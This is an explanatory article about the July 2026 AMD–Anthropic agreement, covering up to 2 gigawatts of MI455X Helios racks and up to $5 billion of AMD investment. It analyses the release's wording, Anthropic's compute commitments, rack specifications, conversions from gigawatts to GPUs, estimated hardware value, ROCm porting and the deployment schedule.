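# The July 2026 AMD–Anthropic deal: up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips and up to $5 billion of investment

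## What did AMD and Anthropic agree in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026 the chipmaker AMD and the AI developer Anthropic announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newest AI processors, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. They also agreed to work together on AMD's software. Nearly everything the two companies have jointly said about the deal is in a press release of a few hundred words, so understanding the deal depends heavily on the release's exact wording.

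### The companies and the unit

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors for personal computers, games consoles and data centres. These include GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel and which AI developers use to train and run their models. Nvidia dominates the GPU market, and AMD is its main challenger. AMD's data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion of the company's $13.4 billion third-quarter revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

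Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to the cover pages of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That document is a late version of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, which put its shares on the stock market in November 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% on a year earlier, with about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to how much they use.

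A gigawatt is one billion watts of electrical power. Companies in these deals use it to measure the amount of hardware because power often limits the size of a data centre. Once a developer knows how many megawatts a site can draw, it knows roughly how many processors the site can hold. Gigawatts also let a developer add up what it gets from AMD, Nvidia and Google. A figure such as "100,000 GPUs" means little unless one knows which GPU, because each generation differs in speed and power draw.

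Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) equates one gigawatt with the power needs of roughly 750,000 American homes. It also reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, which gave it 300 megawatts of capacity. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per processor, and at the same ratio a gigawatt would run some 730,000 processors. AMD's new hardware will have a different ratio, so this figure only illustrates the size of a gigawatt and is not an estimate of what Anthropic will receive.

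How much computing a buyer gets from a given amount of power depends on the chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. A power figure also does not set a price. AMD and Anthropic did not specify whether their 2 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling, and the number of chips depends on which they meant.

### The announcement, term by term

"Up to 2 gigawatts" sets a maximum but no minimum. Anthropic could install only a few hundred megawatts, and every statement about quantity in the joint release that AMD published would still be true. The phrase "first gigawatt" implies that both companies had a second in mind, but they gave no date for it.

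The companies wrote that Anthropic "will deploy" the hardware, which consists of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, AMD's ready-built cabinets. They did not write in the body of the announcement that Anthropic will buy, order or pay for anything. The closest statement is a remark by Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, that "we are securing the capacity we need". Reuters, however, described Anthropic as buying the chips. The companies may have used "deploy" only out of habit, since it is the usual word in such announcements, but it leaves room for an arrangement in which a cloud company buys some of the racks and rents them to Anthropic. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic will get part of the capacity this way.

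The companies promised to start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, but set no date for completing it. A modest first batch of racks in June 2027 would keep that promise. Some coverage made a much stronger claim. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* says the first gigawatt "is scheduled to come online in the first half of 2027", which would mean a full gigawatt installed, powered and running by the end of June. The companies' wording doesn't support that, so the start of deployment is the right test of whether the deal is on schedule.

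The software work is the only part of the deal that the companies described as already under way. They said they "are launching" a multiyear engineering collaboration, in which engineers will use Claude to tune AI workloads for AMD's GPUs and to speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's software for programming them. AMD "will also broadly adopt Claude" in its engineering and product teams, which makes it Anthropic's customer as well as its supplier. These commitments are easy to keep because the companies named no number of years, budget or required result, and "broadly" seems too vague to enforce.

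AMD "has committed to" a strategic equity investment in Anthropic, meaning a purchase of its shares. This is the strongest verb in the release, and it means that AMD, by its own description, had already bound itself by 22 July. The amount is "up to $5 billion" and the timing is "in the future", a phrase that appears in the body of the release but not in its opening summary. Read strictly, a purchase of $500 million in 2030 would meet this commitment. The companies gave no share price or valuation of Anthropic, and they attached no condition to the money. Reuters, however, reported on the same day that the investment depends on "certain deployment milestones", meaning defined stages of installing the hardware, but did not give its source.

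This term has also firmed up the most since July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic named AMD in its offering documents as a buyer of about $2.5 billion of Class N stock, which generally carries no vote. The purchase counts towards the $5 billion ceiling.

In their press release, the companies use firmer language for AMD's side of the deal than for Anthropic's. AMD "has committed" to invest in Anthropic, while Anthropic "will deploy" up to 2 gigawatts of equipment. They never use "commit" for anything Anthropic must do. The contract may well be more balanced, but headlines and articles that describe a "2 gigawatt commitment" by Anthropic go further than the companies did.

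In a legal notice after the text, AMD classes the deployment "and timing thereof", the engineering collaboration and its own commitment to invest as forward-looking statements under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. This American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits when predictions labelled in this way turn out to be wrong. The notice is largely routine, since listed companies in the United States attach one to almost every announcement, and most of the risks AMD lists, from export rules to climate change, have no particular link to Anthropic. A few do bear on the deal: the loss of a significant customer, a shortage of memory chips, and the ability of outside manufacturers to make enough of AMD's products on time. Any of these could leave the deployment short of 2 gigawatts even if neither company misled anyone.

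What the companies left out would fill most of a contract:

- any price, whether per chip, per rack or per gigawatt;
- a minimum quantity that Anthropic must take;
- penalties, if Anthropic takes less or AMD delivers late;
- the sites, or even the countries, where the hardware will stand;
- who will own the hardware;
- the conditions, timing and share price of AMD's investment;
- an end date for any part of the arrangement.

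Companies seldom put such things in a press release. Their absence there is no evidence that the contract lacks them.

### How far is Anthropic bound to buy?

The release is the best source for the outline of the deal because both companies put their names to it. The next best is Anthropic's prospectus, which Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 and amended several times up to 17 November. It is one company's account, but Anthropic wrote it for investors who could sue over a material falsehood, so it is better evidence than any newspaper on the points it covers.

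Anthropic's prospectus describes a July 2026 hardware supply agreement. That is a firmer label than the announcement's "strategic partnership", because a supply agreement is a contract for goods, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic must buy any. A search for the prospectus's wording on purchase obligations under this agreement found none, though the document may still contain some.

The contracts that Anthropic filed with the prospectus do not settle the matter. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the 33 exhibits in the October filing. The inventory includes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases, but no supply agreement with AMD. This omission does not mean that the AMD contract is minor or loose, because the inventory also lists no cloud contract with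 Microsoft, and Anthropic owes Microsoft tens of billions of dollars under one. Even if Anthropic had filed the AMD agreement, it might not have revealed much, since Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements it did file, including the prices it pays for groups of chips.

Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies are examples of firm commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) took the figures from the amendment of 2 November. The Google and Amazon contracts each have a "true-up" clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The last row of the table lists what AMD and Anthropic announced in July.

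| Supplier | Least that Anthropic must spend | Period | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference; it can cancel only over an uncured material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only over a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
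| AMD | None stated in the July release | From the first half of 2027; no end date stated | Not stated |

The comparison is imperfect because the cloud companies rent out capacity by the year, while AMD sells equipment, and an equipment contract would more naturally set a number of racks than a yearly spend. Still, the cloud contracts show that Anthropic is willing to commit to minimum spending when a supplier insists. The three cloud minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had signed for in computing and infrastructure by then, according to Sean.

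The evidence supports a supply contract for up to 2 gigawatts, but neither company has announced a minimum purchase. Anthropic would benefit from having no minimum, because its own customers can mostly cut their use or leave at short notice, as Kahn pointed out, while it must pay much of its computing bill whether or not it needs the capacity. AMD relies on outside manufacturers and scarce memory chips, which it has to arrange well ahead of delivery, so it will want some assurance that Anthropic will buy. An investment of up to $5 billion would also be generous in return for a mere option. Some minimum is therefore likely, though this is an inference. It may cover the first gigawatt, for which the companies gave a start date, and not the second, for which they gave none.

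AMD's quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission are the next best source after the prospectus. They could show AMD's side of the deal, because companies normally record large binding obligations in the notes to their accounts. The report for spring 2026 covers the quarter that ended on 27 June, almost four weeks before the announcement. Its balance sheet gives no sum for commitments and refers readers to a note, which is standard practice. It lists assets of $84.5 billion, so the full $5 billion investment would equal about 6% of AMD's assets. The third-quarter report is the first to cover a period that includes 22 July, so it is the first place to look for AMD's accounting of the deal.

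The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the deal. According to Reuters, the *Journal* reported that Anthropic would put some of the AMD chips in its own data centres and lease more capacity from cloud providers, and that AMD was in talks to backstop Anthropic's future data-centre leases. A lease backstop is a promise to cover a tenant's payments if the tenant fails to make them. AMD was only in talks, so the backstop was not yet agreed, and the joint release doesn't mention it. Reuters valued the hardware at "tens of billions" of dollars. The companies did not give a value for the hardware, but AMD executives had previously said that a gigawatt can cost a double-digit number of billions, so the estimate follows if Anthropic takes at least a gigawatt.

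Later write-ups mostly rely on these few texts and add little evidence. The most careful ones note what is still unknown. For example, btw.media described the investment as staged by milestones, but noted that the valuation, the price per share and the exact test for each instalment were not public, and that the announcement did not mean AMD had paid $5 billion.

### How the deal came about

Anthropic was short of computing capacity throughout the first half of 2026. It called the market for compute "intensely competitive" in its prospectus and listed failure to secure enough of it as a business risk (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the second quarter, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense. The Colossus 1 rental in May was one attempt to get more capacity, and it grew into a series of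 deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. In mid-July, a week before the AMD announcement, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for as much as $10 billion over two years.

Besides needing more computing power, Anthropic gets much of what it has from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. As Forlini noted, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has spent years on software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any single supplier. AMD fits that aim well because it sells chips to the cloud companies but has no large cloud business that would compete with Anthropic for capacity.

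Rumours of a deal circulated from April 2026. In *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*, Mujtaba reported "chatter" that tight supply had pushed Anthropic towards AMD's next generation of GPUs. He named no source, and Anthropic had just announced several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, so another large supplier might have seemed unnecessary. The rumour proved right about the customer and the product.

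Better evidence appeared on Sunday 19 July, when the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a senior director at AMD had accidentally left a configuration file in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file listed Anthropic as a "customer" with 30 priority points, the maximum, putting it level with companies such as Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had until then disclosed only Nvidia, Amazon and Google as suppliers. The file was good evidence that AMD already treated Anthropic as an important customer, but it didn't show the size of any new order. Investors were expecting something by the time of the announcement three days later. Morningstar's *AMD*, a note to investors, mentions rumours "in recent days" and welcomes Anthropic as AMD's third leading AI customer after OpenAI and Meta.

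The companies then explained the entry in the file in their joint release. They wrote that the new deployment builds on Anthropic's "existing use" of the MI355X, the GPU that AMD was selling before the MI450 generation. They did not disclose how many MI355Xs Anthropic uses or when it started using them. Still, this earlier use makes the larger plan more believable, because moving AI models from Nvidia's software to AMD's takes real engineering work, and Anthropic had done at least some of it before agreeing to the deal.

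## What hardware and software does the deal cover, and what is it worth?

The deal covers Helios racks, each of which combines 72 of AMD's MI455X GPUs with the CPUs, networking and software they need to work as one machine. Two gigawatts would power an estimated 5,400 to 8,100 racks, or 390,000 to 585,000 GPUs, depending mainly on whether the two gigawatts include cooling. Based on AMD's remarks about earlier deals, a deployment of that size would bring the company an estimated $20 billion or more in revenue, and probably more than $30 billion.

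### Inside a Helios rack

Developers have typically bought GPUs in servers of eight and wired the servers together. Helios makes the whole rack one system, according to AMD's technical post about the launch. Each rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU, and six trays of switches that connect the GPUs. Anthropic will use the standard MI455X, while Meta is getting a custom chip from the same generation.

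AMD designs the Helios rack, and manufacturers such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro build their own versions. AMD's product page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale". AMD and Anthropic did not name a manufacturer in their July release.

The table lists the main parts, with figures from the specifications that AMD publishes for the rack.

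| Part | Amount per rack | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MI455X GPUs | 72, with a combined peak of 2.9 exaFLOPS | Do the calculations for training and running models |
| GPU memory | 31 terabytes | Holds the model where the GPUs can read it quickly |
| "Venice" CPUs | 18 | Prepare data and hand work to the GPUs |
| Switches inside the rack | 12, carrying up to 260 terabytes a second | Let the 72 GPUs exchange results |
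| Pensando network cards | Up to 43 terabytes a second | Connect the rack to other racks |

A language model is essentially a large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, the GPUs use the weights to predict pieces of text, measure how wrong the predictions are and adjust the weights slightly, many times over. When a customer uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the GPUs produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In both cases, most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

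A peak of 2.9 exaFLOPS means 2.9 billion billion calculations a second. The rack can reach that peak only with four-bit numbers, which are quick to process but imprecise. With eight-bit numbers, the peak is 1.4 exaFLOPS. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and real models run slower because the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data.

Much of that waiting is for memory. The GPUs have to read weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often limits how fast a model can write. According to AMD's specifications, each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory and can read 23.3 terabytes a second, so it could read its entire memory about 54 times a second. (AMD's product page for the rack gives an apparently older figure of 19.6 terabytes a second.) A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, would take up 500 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for one GPU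 but less than 2% of the rack's memory. The rest can hold more copies of the model and the intermediate results that the GPUs store for each open conversation. Those results grow with the length of the text, so a rack with more memory can serve more people or handle longer documents.

The CPUs run ordinary software. They load training data, send the GPUs instructions and do the jobs that GPUs do badly. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* (2026) points out that those jobs have multiplied as developers turn models into agents, which look up information and use other programs between calculations. Slow CPUs would waste expensive GPUs, and AMD warns in *AI Infrastructure, A System-Level Challenge* that GPUs waiting for instructions can slow down a whole cluster.

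The GPUs in a rack can split one model because each can reach any other through a single switch. Traffic between racks goes through the Pensando network cards, at about a sixth of the total speed of the links within a rack, so engineers try to keep the GPUs that exchange the most data in the same rack. Training a large model takes many racks, and their GPUs have to repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights, so slow links between racks would delay the entire job. Another type of Pensando chip encrypts traffic, balances loads and tracks delays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

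With thousands of racks, some part will nearly always be broken, and AMD designed Helios to keep running when that happens. AMD says in its technical post that losing one of the 12 switches reduces the bandwidth inside the rack by about 8%. Technicians can replace a tray without shutting down the others. Operators can divide a rack into isolated groups, so a faulty GPU interrupts only its own group's work. These are design specifications, and customers have not had Helios long enough to show how often racks fail.

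Each MI455X can draw up to 2,500 watts, according to a product brief from AMD (2026), so the 72 GPUs together can draw up to 180 kilowatts. The whole rack can draw up to 246 kilowatts in a design that AMD developed with Schneider Electric, a maker of power and cooling equipment. That is roughly 20 times as much as a conventional rack of business servers, according to Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026). ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), a technical review, gives a similar figure of more than 245 kilowatts. AMD says that liquid flowing through the trays carries away about 89% of the heat and air removes the rest.

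The MI455X is a large improvement on the MI355X, which Anthropic already uses. ServeTheHome lists four times the peak speed for low-precision calculations, 1.5 times the memory and 2.9 times the memory speed. Maximum power rises about 1.8 times, from 1,400 to 2,500 watts. The deal is measured in gigawatts, and each gigawatt of MI455X chips therefore gives Anthropic slightly more than twice the peak low-precision computing of a gigawatt of MI355X chips.

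Helios is harder to compare with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's competing system. AMD claimed at the launch that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar. According to a footnote in the launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's own laboratory estimated this figure for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, using projected hourly prices for each system. If Nvidia's customers end up paying less than AMD projected, the advantage shrinks or disappears. In AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Lisa Su also claimed up to 15% more output at the same rack power. That comparison doesn't depend on prices, but it also comes from AMD. Helios's clearest advantage is memory, since each MI455X has 50% more than Nvidia's Rubin GPU.

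### From gigawatts to racks and GPUs

To convert gigawatts into racks, divide the power of the site by the power that each rack needs, including its share of cooling and electrical losses:

Racks = site power ÷ (power per rack × overhead)

GPUs = 72 × racks

The overhead is the ratio of a site's total power use to the power that reaches its computing equipment. Schneider Electric claims an overhead as low as 1.12 for its Helios design at full load, and Fierce Network gives an industry average of about 1.5. With an overhead of 1.5, a 246-kilowatt rack needs 369 kilowatts of site power. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it would support about 2,710 racks, or about 195,000 GPUs.

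| What the gigawatts count | Overhead | 1 gigawatt | 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sites, low case | 1.5 | 2,710 racks; 195,000 GPUs | 5,420 racks; 390,000 GPUs |
| Whole sites, high case | 1.12 | 3,630 racks; 261,000 GPUs | 7,260 racks; 523,000 GPUs |
| Racks only | None | 4,070 racks; 293,000 GPUs | 8,130 racks; 585,000 GPUs |

Neither company has said which of these the deal's gigawatts count, but AMD's wording in such deals suggests they count equipment. Its July release referred to gigawatts of GPUs, not of data centres. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, explained on a conference call in February 2026 that the company's agreement with Meta measures progress in gigawatts of GPUs shipped (transcript in AMD, 2026). This makes sense because AMD knows what it has shipped but doesn't control how efficiently a customer cools a building. The figures for racks only are therefore the most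 likely of the three. Read literally, 2 gigawatts "of GPUs" would exclude even the CPUs and switches and come to 800,000 GPUs, but that reading seems too literal.

These counts could be too high or too low. Storage and the switches between racks also need power, which leaves less for Helios. But 246 kilowatts is a maximum, so an operator who expects few racks to reach it at the same time could install more.

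An MI455X with its share of the rack takes about 3.4 kilowatts, so even the highest count for one gigawatt is less than half of the 730,000 processors implied by Colossus 1's ratio of processors to power. This is a good reason not to compare AI data centres by chip count.

Schneider Electric's design groups racks into clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, enough for 42 racks with about 3,000 GPUs. At that size, Anthropic would need roughly 96 clusters to install one gigawatt of equipment, and twice as many for the full deal.

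### The value of the hardware

AMD's remarks about its earlier deals allow a somewhat narrower estimate than the "tens of billions of dollars" that Reuters reported. On the February call, Hu said the Meta deployment would generate "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" in data-centre AI revenue. Su later described the source of this revenue as "let's call it the GPUs". Both were describing AMD's revenue, which is only part of a data centre's cost.

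A double-digit number of billions per gigawatt means at least $10 billion, so 2 gigawatts at similar prices would bring AMD at least $20 billion. AMD's 6-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI suggests a higher figure. AllMind AI, a financial data service, put that agreement's potential revenue at more than $100 billion in a summary of AMD's results. That is about $17 billion per gigawatt, or $33 billion for two. The real figure may be higher, because an analyst on the Meta call suggested that OpenAI was at the lower end of AMD's price range, and Su did not dispute it. AMD's whole data-centre business would bring in about $34 billion over a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

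The $33 billion estimate assumes that Anthropic takes both gigawatts and pays about what OpenAI pays. If it takes only the first, AMD gets half as much, or about $17 billion. The OpenAI agreement also runs over several years, during which prices may change, and a customer buying 6 gigawatts can probably negotiate a lower price than one buying 2. At about 4,070 racks per gigawatt, $17 billion is roughly $4 million per rack, or a little under $60,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack's other components.

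A working data centre costs considerably more than this because it also needs land, a building, a grid connection, cooling, storage, staff and years of electricity. The manufacturers that assemble the racks also need to cover their costs and make a profit. Anthropic's bill may be quite different from AMD's revenue, especially for any capacity it rents. For that capacity, it would pay a cloud company over several years for the hardware, building and power, plus a margin.

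### Making Claude run on AMD's software

A fast GPU can still run slowly if the software doesn't suit it, and software has long been AMD's weak point. According to Data Center Frontier, AMD has found it harder to build an ecosystem to rival Nvidia's, whose CUDA software most AI developers know well, than to make competitive chips. In August, Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, still called Nvidia's CUDA advantage "formidable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

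ROCm is AMD's answer to CUDA. The companies have not described how Anthropic moves Claude to it, but porting any large model involves broadly the same work:

1. Engineers first get the model to run at all. Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and ROCm supports both. Its compiler then translates the model into instructions for AMD's GPUs.
2. They then rework the kernels, the short programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The fastest kernels exploit the details of one chip, so a kernel written for an Nvidia GPU usually needs substantial changes to run well on AMD's.
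3. They decide how to divide the model among the GPUs, and arrange the work so that the GPUs can calculate while data is moving between them.
4. Finally, they check the answers. Chips and number formats differ in how they round, and small differences can add up over billions of calculations, so the ported model may give worse answers even when it runs fast.

Anthropic's experience with the MI355X will help less than one might expect because the MI455X has a new internal architecture. ServeTheHome describes it as AMD's biggest change to its server GPUs since the Instinct line began almost a decade ago. Kernels Anthropic tuned for the older chip will probably need retuning.

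This is the work that AMD and Anthropic want Claude to speed up. It suits an AI model because a computer can check the results. Engineers can ask Claude for many versions of a kernel, throw out those that give wrong answers, time the rest and keep the fastest. The companies have not said whether they do this.

Anthropic gains directly if the tuned workloads include Claude, because each gigawatt would then serve more customers. Improvements to ROCm also help AMD's other customers. Su said on the Meta call that at least 95% of the software work for Meta's custom chip would carry over to them, because the chips share an architecture. By the same logic, much of what Claude adds to ROCm will help OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Anthropic. The companies haven't disclosed whether Anthropic can keep its best kernels private.

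The day after the deal, AMD launched ROCm.ai, a platform that helps coding agents write programs for its chips. It supports OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor as well as Claude. AMD has separately promised to adopt Claude, presumably for people who design chips as well as those who write software. It has not disclosed how many of its engineers use Claude or what it pays.

Few results are public so far. In August, Su repeated the terms of the collaboration. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in November she said Anthropic was among the customers that had brought their first Helios racks online, and that customers were running their latest models with "very strong performance". This is decent evidence that Anthropic already has models working on the MI455X, but Su gave no measurements and didn't attribute any of the performance to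 code that Claude wrote. AMD published its most striking figure, that the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X, on 23 July, one day after announcing the collaboration. It obtained that figure with a DeepSeek model, so the result is little evidence of what Claude has contributed.

### Why Anthropic runs on several kinds of chip

Anthropic now has to maintain versions of its software for four companies' chips, which is a lot of engineering work. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in the July release that a range of hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". For example, reading a long document takes mostly calculation, while writing the reply depends more on memory speed, and training needs fast links between many racks. The MI455X has a large memory, so it should be good at serving many long conversations at once. Brown mentioned both training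 and serving Claude, but neither company has said which models or tasks will run on AMD's hardware.

SiliconANGLE gives a different reason, which is that large AI companies buy from several suppliers to avoid bottlenecks. Before the AMD deal, Anthropic had announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt of additional Nvidia capacity, on top of its TPU orders. Supply probably mattered more than Brown's reason in 2026, because Anthropic was short of computing power and another source was worth having even if AMD's chips were no better than the others at any particular task.

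Having several suppliers should also help Anthropic negotiate prices, but only for work it can move from one chip to another. If Claude makes porting easy, Anthropic can move more of its work to AMD, but it can also move that work away more easily if Nvidia, Google or Amazon makes a better offer.

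## When and where will the systems be installed, and who will own them?

Anthropic is due to start installing the first gigawatt of AMD hardware by the end of June 2027. The companies haven't named any sites or said when the first gigawatt will be finished, and they have given no dates for the second. Anthropic will probably buy some of the racks for buildings it leases and rent others from cloud companies, most likely including Microsoft. AMD's production appears to be on schedule, and Anthropic had its first Helios racks running by early November 2026.

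### The schedule

Like Tom's Hardware, other outlets turned the announced start into a delivery date. Constantin (2026), in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts*, summarised it as "First GW ships H1 2027". *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the companies plan to have the hardware "up and running" in 2027, without separating the first gigawatt from the second. The Energy Mag's *AMD, Anthropic Strike AI Chips Deal with up to 2 GW* (2026) correctly reports that the first gigawatt only begins in the first half of 2027.

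A full gigawatt by the end of June would also be hard to reconcile with AMD's production plans. At about 4,070 racks per gigawatt, Anthropic would have to receive about 157 racks a week from January. AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in all of 2027, which averages about 235 racks a week. An analyst mentioned the 3-gigawatt figure in a question on AMD's November earnings call, and Lisa Su did not dispute it in the answer Kovar reports. Anthropic would need two-thirds of that weekly average for six months, leaving a third for all other customers, including OpenAI and Meta, which have each ordered three times as much as Anthropic. AMD is still increasing production, so its output early in the year will probably be below the average, and Anthropic's share would have to be even larger.

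Anthropic's order of Google TPUs gives a better idea of the likely pace. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a loan for more than a gigawatt of these chips. The lenders expect to pay it out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If AMD's first gigawatt takes as long, Anthropic will finish installing it some time in 2028. BTW Media points out that AMD and Anthropic left open whether that gigawatt will arrive in phases, but phased delivery would suit the way companies build large data centres, since technicians can fill one hall with racks while electricians are still working on the next.

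A different problem for the second gigawatt may be the age of its chips. AMD plans to release its MI500 GPUs in 2027 and MI600 GPUs in 2028, but the July announcement covers only the MI450 Series. If Anthropic starts on the second gigawatt after completing the first, it could be installing MI450s when AMD already sells two newer generations. Anthropic would then presumably want newer chips or a lower price, but the companies have not disclosed whether the contract entitles it to either.

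### Where Helios stands in December 2026

By AMD's account, Helios has moved from launch to early use at five large customers in a little over three months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2026 | Microsoft announces that it will deploy Helios on Azure, its cloud service |
| 23 July 2026 | AMD launches Helios and describes it as "now in production"; Meta is testing racks |
| July to September 2026 | AMD starts shipping the MI455X "in volume" |
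| By 3 November 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first racks online |
| October to December 2026 | AMD expects deployments to rise substantially as more manufacturers start shipping racks |
| First half of 2027 | Deployment of Anthropic's first gigawatt is due to begin |

AMD has kept to the dates it gave in the summer. In August, S&P Global (2026) reported that shipments would begin in the third quarter, and they did. According to AMD's launch announcement, OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, and Su said on 3 November that OpenAI was among the customers that had already done so. AMD reported no delay when it released its third-quarter results. In the results statement, which Blackwood quotes, Su said she expected growth to accelerate in the fourth quarter "as we scale Helios and Venice production".

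These statements don't give the number of racks AMD has shipped. "In volume" refers to the GPUs, which may spend weeks at a manufacturer after leaving AMD before they become part of a working rack. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were only about to begin shipping their versions in the fourth quarter, according to Kovar, so few complete racks were probably in use by early November.

AMD's revenue supports this. Its data-centre sales rose 27% between the second and third quarters, according to Blackwood, an increase of about $1.8 billion. At the earlier estimate of $17 billion per gigawatt, that would buy only about 0.1 gigawatts of Helios even if none of the increase came from server CPUs, and AMD says they contributed a lot. The figure could be higher if customers bought Helios in place of AMD's older GPUs, because those sales would not show up as growth. Still, 3 gigawatts in 2027 means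 an average of 0.75 gigawatts a quarter, so most of AMD's expansion is yet to come.

Anthropic's first racks came online months before the first half of 2027. They are most likely for testing, because a developer would want to run its models on a few racks before filling a building with them. AMD and Anthropic have not said that deployment of the first gigawatt has started early. The racks lower one risk to the schedule, since Anthropic's engineers can find software problems now instead of in a half-finished data centre next summer.

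### How a delay elsewhere could reach Anthropic

To make the MI455X, AMD needs inputs that are scarce across the industry, including memory and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one chip. If AMD ran short of any of them, it would have to decide which customers to supply first.

Suppose AMD plans to deliver 750 megawatts of Helios in one quarter and delivers only 500. If it cuts every order by the same proportion, each customer gets two-thirds of what it expected. If it fills the orders with the earliest dates first, the customers with the latest dates absorb the entire shortfall of 250 megawatts. AMD has not disclosed how it would ration supply, but it might put OpenAI and Meta first because both have larger orders than Anthropic, and OpenAI's deployment began before Anthropic's was due to start.

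A design fault could delay Anthropic even if AMD had plenty of chips. If OpenAI or Meta found, for instance, that a cooling connector leaked after three months of heavy use, AMD would have to fix the part in racks it had already delivered and change it in those it had yet to build. But Anthropic would also benefit from starting later, because other customers would already have found some of the faults.

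Delays at other customers' sites could help Anthropic. If a building is late or has no power, AMD may offer the racks meant for it to whichever customer has space ready. Racks with the standard MI455X should be fairly easy to redirect, but Anthropic could not simply take over those with the custom chip AMD is making for Meta.

In November, Su tried to reassure investors about AMD's parts and its customers' buildings. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she had visited Taiwan in October to meet suppliers, including TSMC, and afterwards said AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year. She told analysts that AMD had worked to secure the wafers, packaging and memory it needed, and that it had "good visibility" of the land and power its customers would have in 2027. AMD is better placed to know about its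 parts than about its customers' buildings, where local opposition, a late transformer or a slow grid connection can upset a plan that looked sound a few months before.

A small first batch would be enough to meet the start date, so problems would more likely slow the increase in capacity during the second half of 2027 than delay the start.

### Sites and owners

AMD and Anthropic have not published the location of any data centre for this hardware, including the one where Anthropic's first racks are running. In the summer, *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* described the data centres as "as-yet-undetermined", which is probably out of date for at least part of the deployment. According to Kovar, when Su was asked about the 2027 plans on the November call, she said that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data centres and locations. She was speaking about AMD's customers in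 general, but the 2027 plans include Anthropic's first gigawatt.

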